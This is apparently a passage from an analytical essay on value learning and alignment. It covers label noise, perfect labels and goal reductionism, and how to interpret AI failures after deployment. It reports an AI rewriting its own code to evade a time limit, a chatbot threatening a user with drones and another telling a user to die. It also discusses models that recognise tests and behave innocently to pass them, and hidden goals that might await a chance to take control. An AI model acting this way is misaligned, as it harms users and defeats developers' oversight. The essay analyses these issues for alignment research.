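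Random errors can also make consistent preferences look inconsistent. A person with a consistent ranking of three options might answer each pairwise comparison wrongly 20% of the time, independently. Their answers would form a cycle if they got only the comparison between best and worst wrong (a 12.8% chance) or only the other two wrong (3.2%), so 16% of such people would seem to have circular preferences. A researcher who took those cycles at face value would mistake label noise for a lack of values to learn. Disagreement between people and changes of mind between surveys can also look like inconsistency, but neither shows that an individual has no values to learn.

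The participant who called the framework doomed was making a narrower claim than "there is nothing to learn". By a true utility function, he meant a single function that would lead to the best outcome if a machine maximised it perfectly. Another participant thought that one could still infer the range of values people hold and how experience changes them. He also cited Eric Drexler's suggestion that enormous gains may be available that count as improvements under every human value system. If so, a machine could do much good without resolving the conflicts between those systems.

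The narrower claim still holds. When a person's preferences really are circular, a method that gives each option one score must add something that isn't in the preferences, and a machine that maximises the scores will act on that addition. There is little evidence about how much this matters, which depends on how many cycles remain when the same people answer again after time to reflect, and whether those cycles concern trivial or serious choices.

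### Perfect labels

If label noise causes wrong values, perfect labels might seem to guarantee right ones. Few people defend this explicitly, but Belrose and Pope come close when they argue that a system trained to behave correctly will be "aimed at the right things" in every sense that matters in practice.

Belrose and Pope reach this view through a puzzle about frogs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that where small black dots are nearly always flies, a frog that aims at flies catches the same meals as a frog that aims at black dots. Natural selection can't favour one over the other, and Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he wrongly assumed that a frog has one precise inner goal. On their view, which they call goal reductionism, talk of goals summarises patterns of behaviour. Evolution and training therefore only have to produce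 the right behaviour in the situations a creature or system is likely to meet, which is easier than Fodor supposed.

Reductionism does remove some problems. If two systems would behave identically in every possible situation, the question of which one has the right goal may have no useful answer. But a fly-seeking frog and a dot-seeking frog would behave differently if offered black pellets, because only the dot-seeking frog would snap at them. Flawless feedback on earlier meals could still leave that difference undetected, since perfect labels remove errors from the cases in the data without adding the missing ones. Friedl and colleagues' honest system and evaluation simulator both get full marks for the same reason.

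Belrose and Pope restrict their claim to likely scenarios, and they say it is a major open question which learnt patterns will be influential in unfamiliar ones. They therefore disagree with their critics partly about what counts as likely. A chance to take control without detection may come up rarely or never in training, but one occurrence could matter more than a million ordinary conversations.

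The disagreement is also partly about whether goals explain anything. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital system in which a language model proposes several surgical plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. One could call avoiding lawsuits the system's inner goal. If it considered vastly more plans, they expect it would find some that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre, but they don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery. Carlsmith replies that some goals do explain behaviour more robustly. A person who buys a flight because they want to go to New York represents that aim and how the ticket serves it, and will find another route if the airline cancels. Current AI systems may resemble either case, and the more they plan like the traveller, the less their past behaviour alone can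 be used to predict what they will do.

Perfect labels would determine how a system behaves if the data also covered every kind of situation that matters and the learner fitted the data closely. A more realistic claim is that better labels remove one cause of failure and make the others easier to diagnose, because a mistake on familiar inputs can no longer come from the labels.

### A failure in a new setting

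People make the opposite inference from failures. When a system behaves well in training but does something alarming in use, they conclude that it had the wrong values all along. Arvan draws such a conclusion from several incidents. Microsoft's Copilot told a user that it could send an army of drones after him. Sakana AI's system for scientific research rewrote its own code to get around a time limit. Google's Gemini told a user to die. According to Arvan, models keep surprising their developers because some misaligned goals are always consistent with the results of safety tests, and a model can best achieve such goals by hiding them.

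Hidden goals could produce such incidents, but so could many other things. A threat about drones may be a continuation of a strange conversation, written by a system with no plan to carry it out. We would expect a system to rewrite a time limit if it was trying to finish its experiments and had no reason to treat the limit as part of the task. That would be a fault in its training, but not a hidden goal. A system can also lose its competence, as in the example of the game with altered contrast. And openly threatening users would be a poor strategy for a system that aimed to hide its goals until it had power.

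"All along" adds the claim that the wrong value was there from the beginning, which need not be true. A system that keeps learning or keeps a memory may acquire a disposition after its developers have finished testing it, and one that reasons at length about its instructions may reach a conclusion it never reached in training. The remedy for a value that was present earlier is better training or better tests, while the remedy for one that develops in use is continued monitoring.

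The stronger conclusion would have more support if the system's failures consistently favoured one outcome across very different situations, and if the system pursued that outcome competently when obstacles changed. Finding the same tendency in a copy saved before release would also help. Differences between the system's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use are also informative. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and behave innocently to pass tests they would otherwise fail. If a model behaves differently on the same task only because it believes nobody is checking, unfamiliar inputs are a poor explanation. Even so, the model may have learnt to follow rules strictly in tests without having any long-term goal that its good behaviour protects.

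MIRI's own conclusion does not require establishing what the system's goals were. The title is about how far developers can control their systems, and an incident can be evidence of poor control whether it came from a hidden goal, a loss of competence or a value that formed after release. Supporting a claim about control in general would still require knowing how often such incidents happen and how often developers prevent them.
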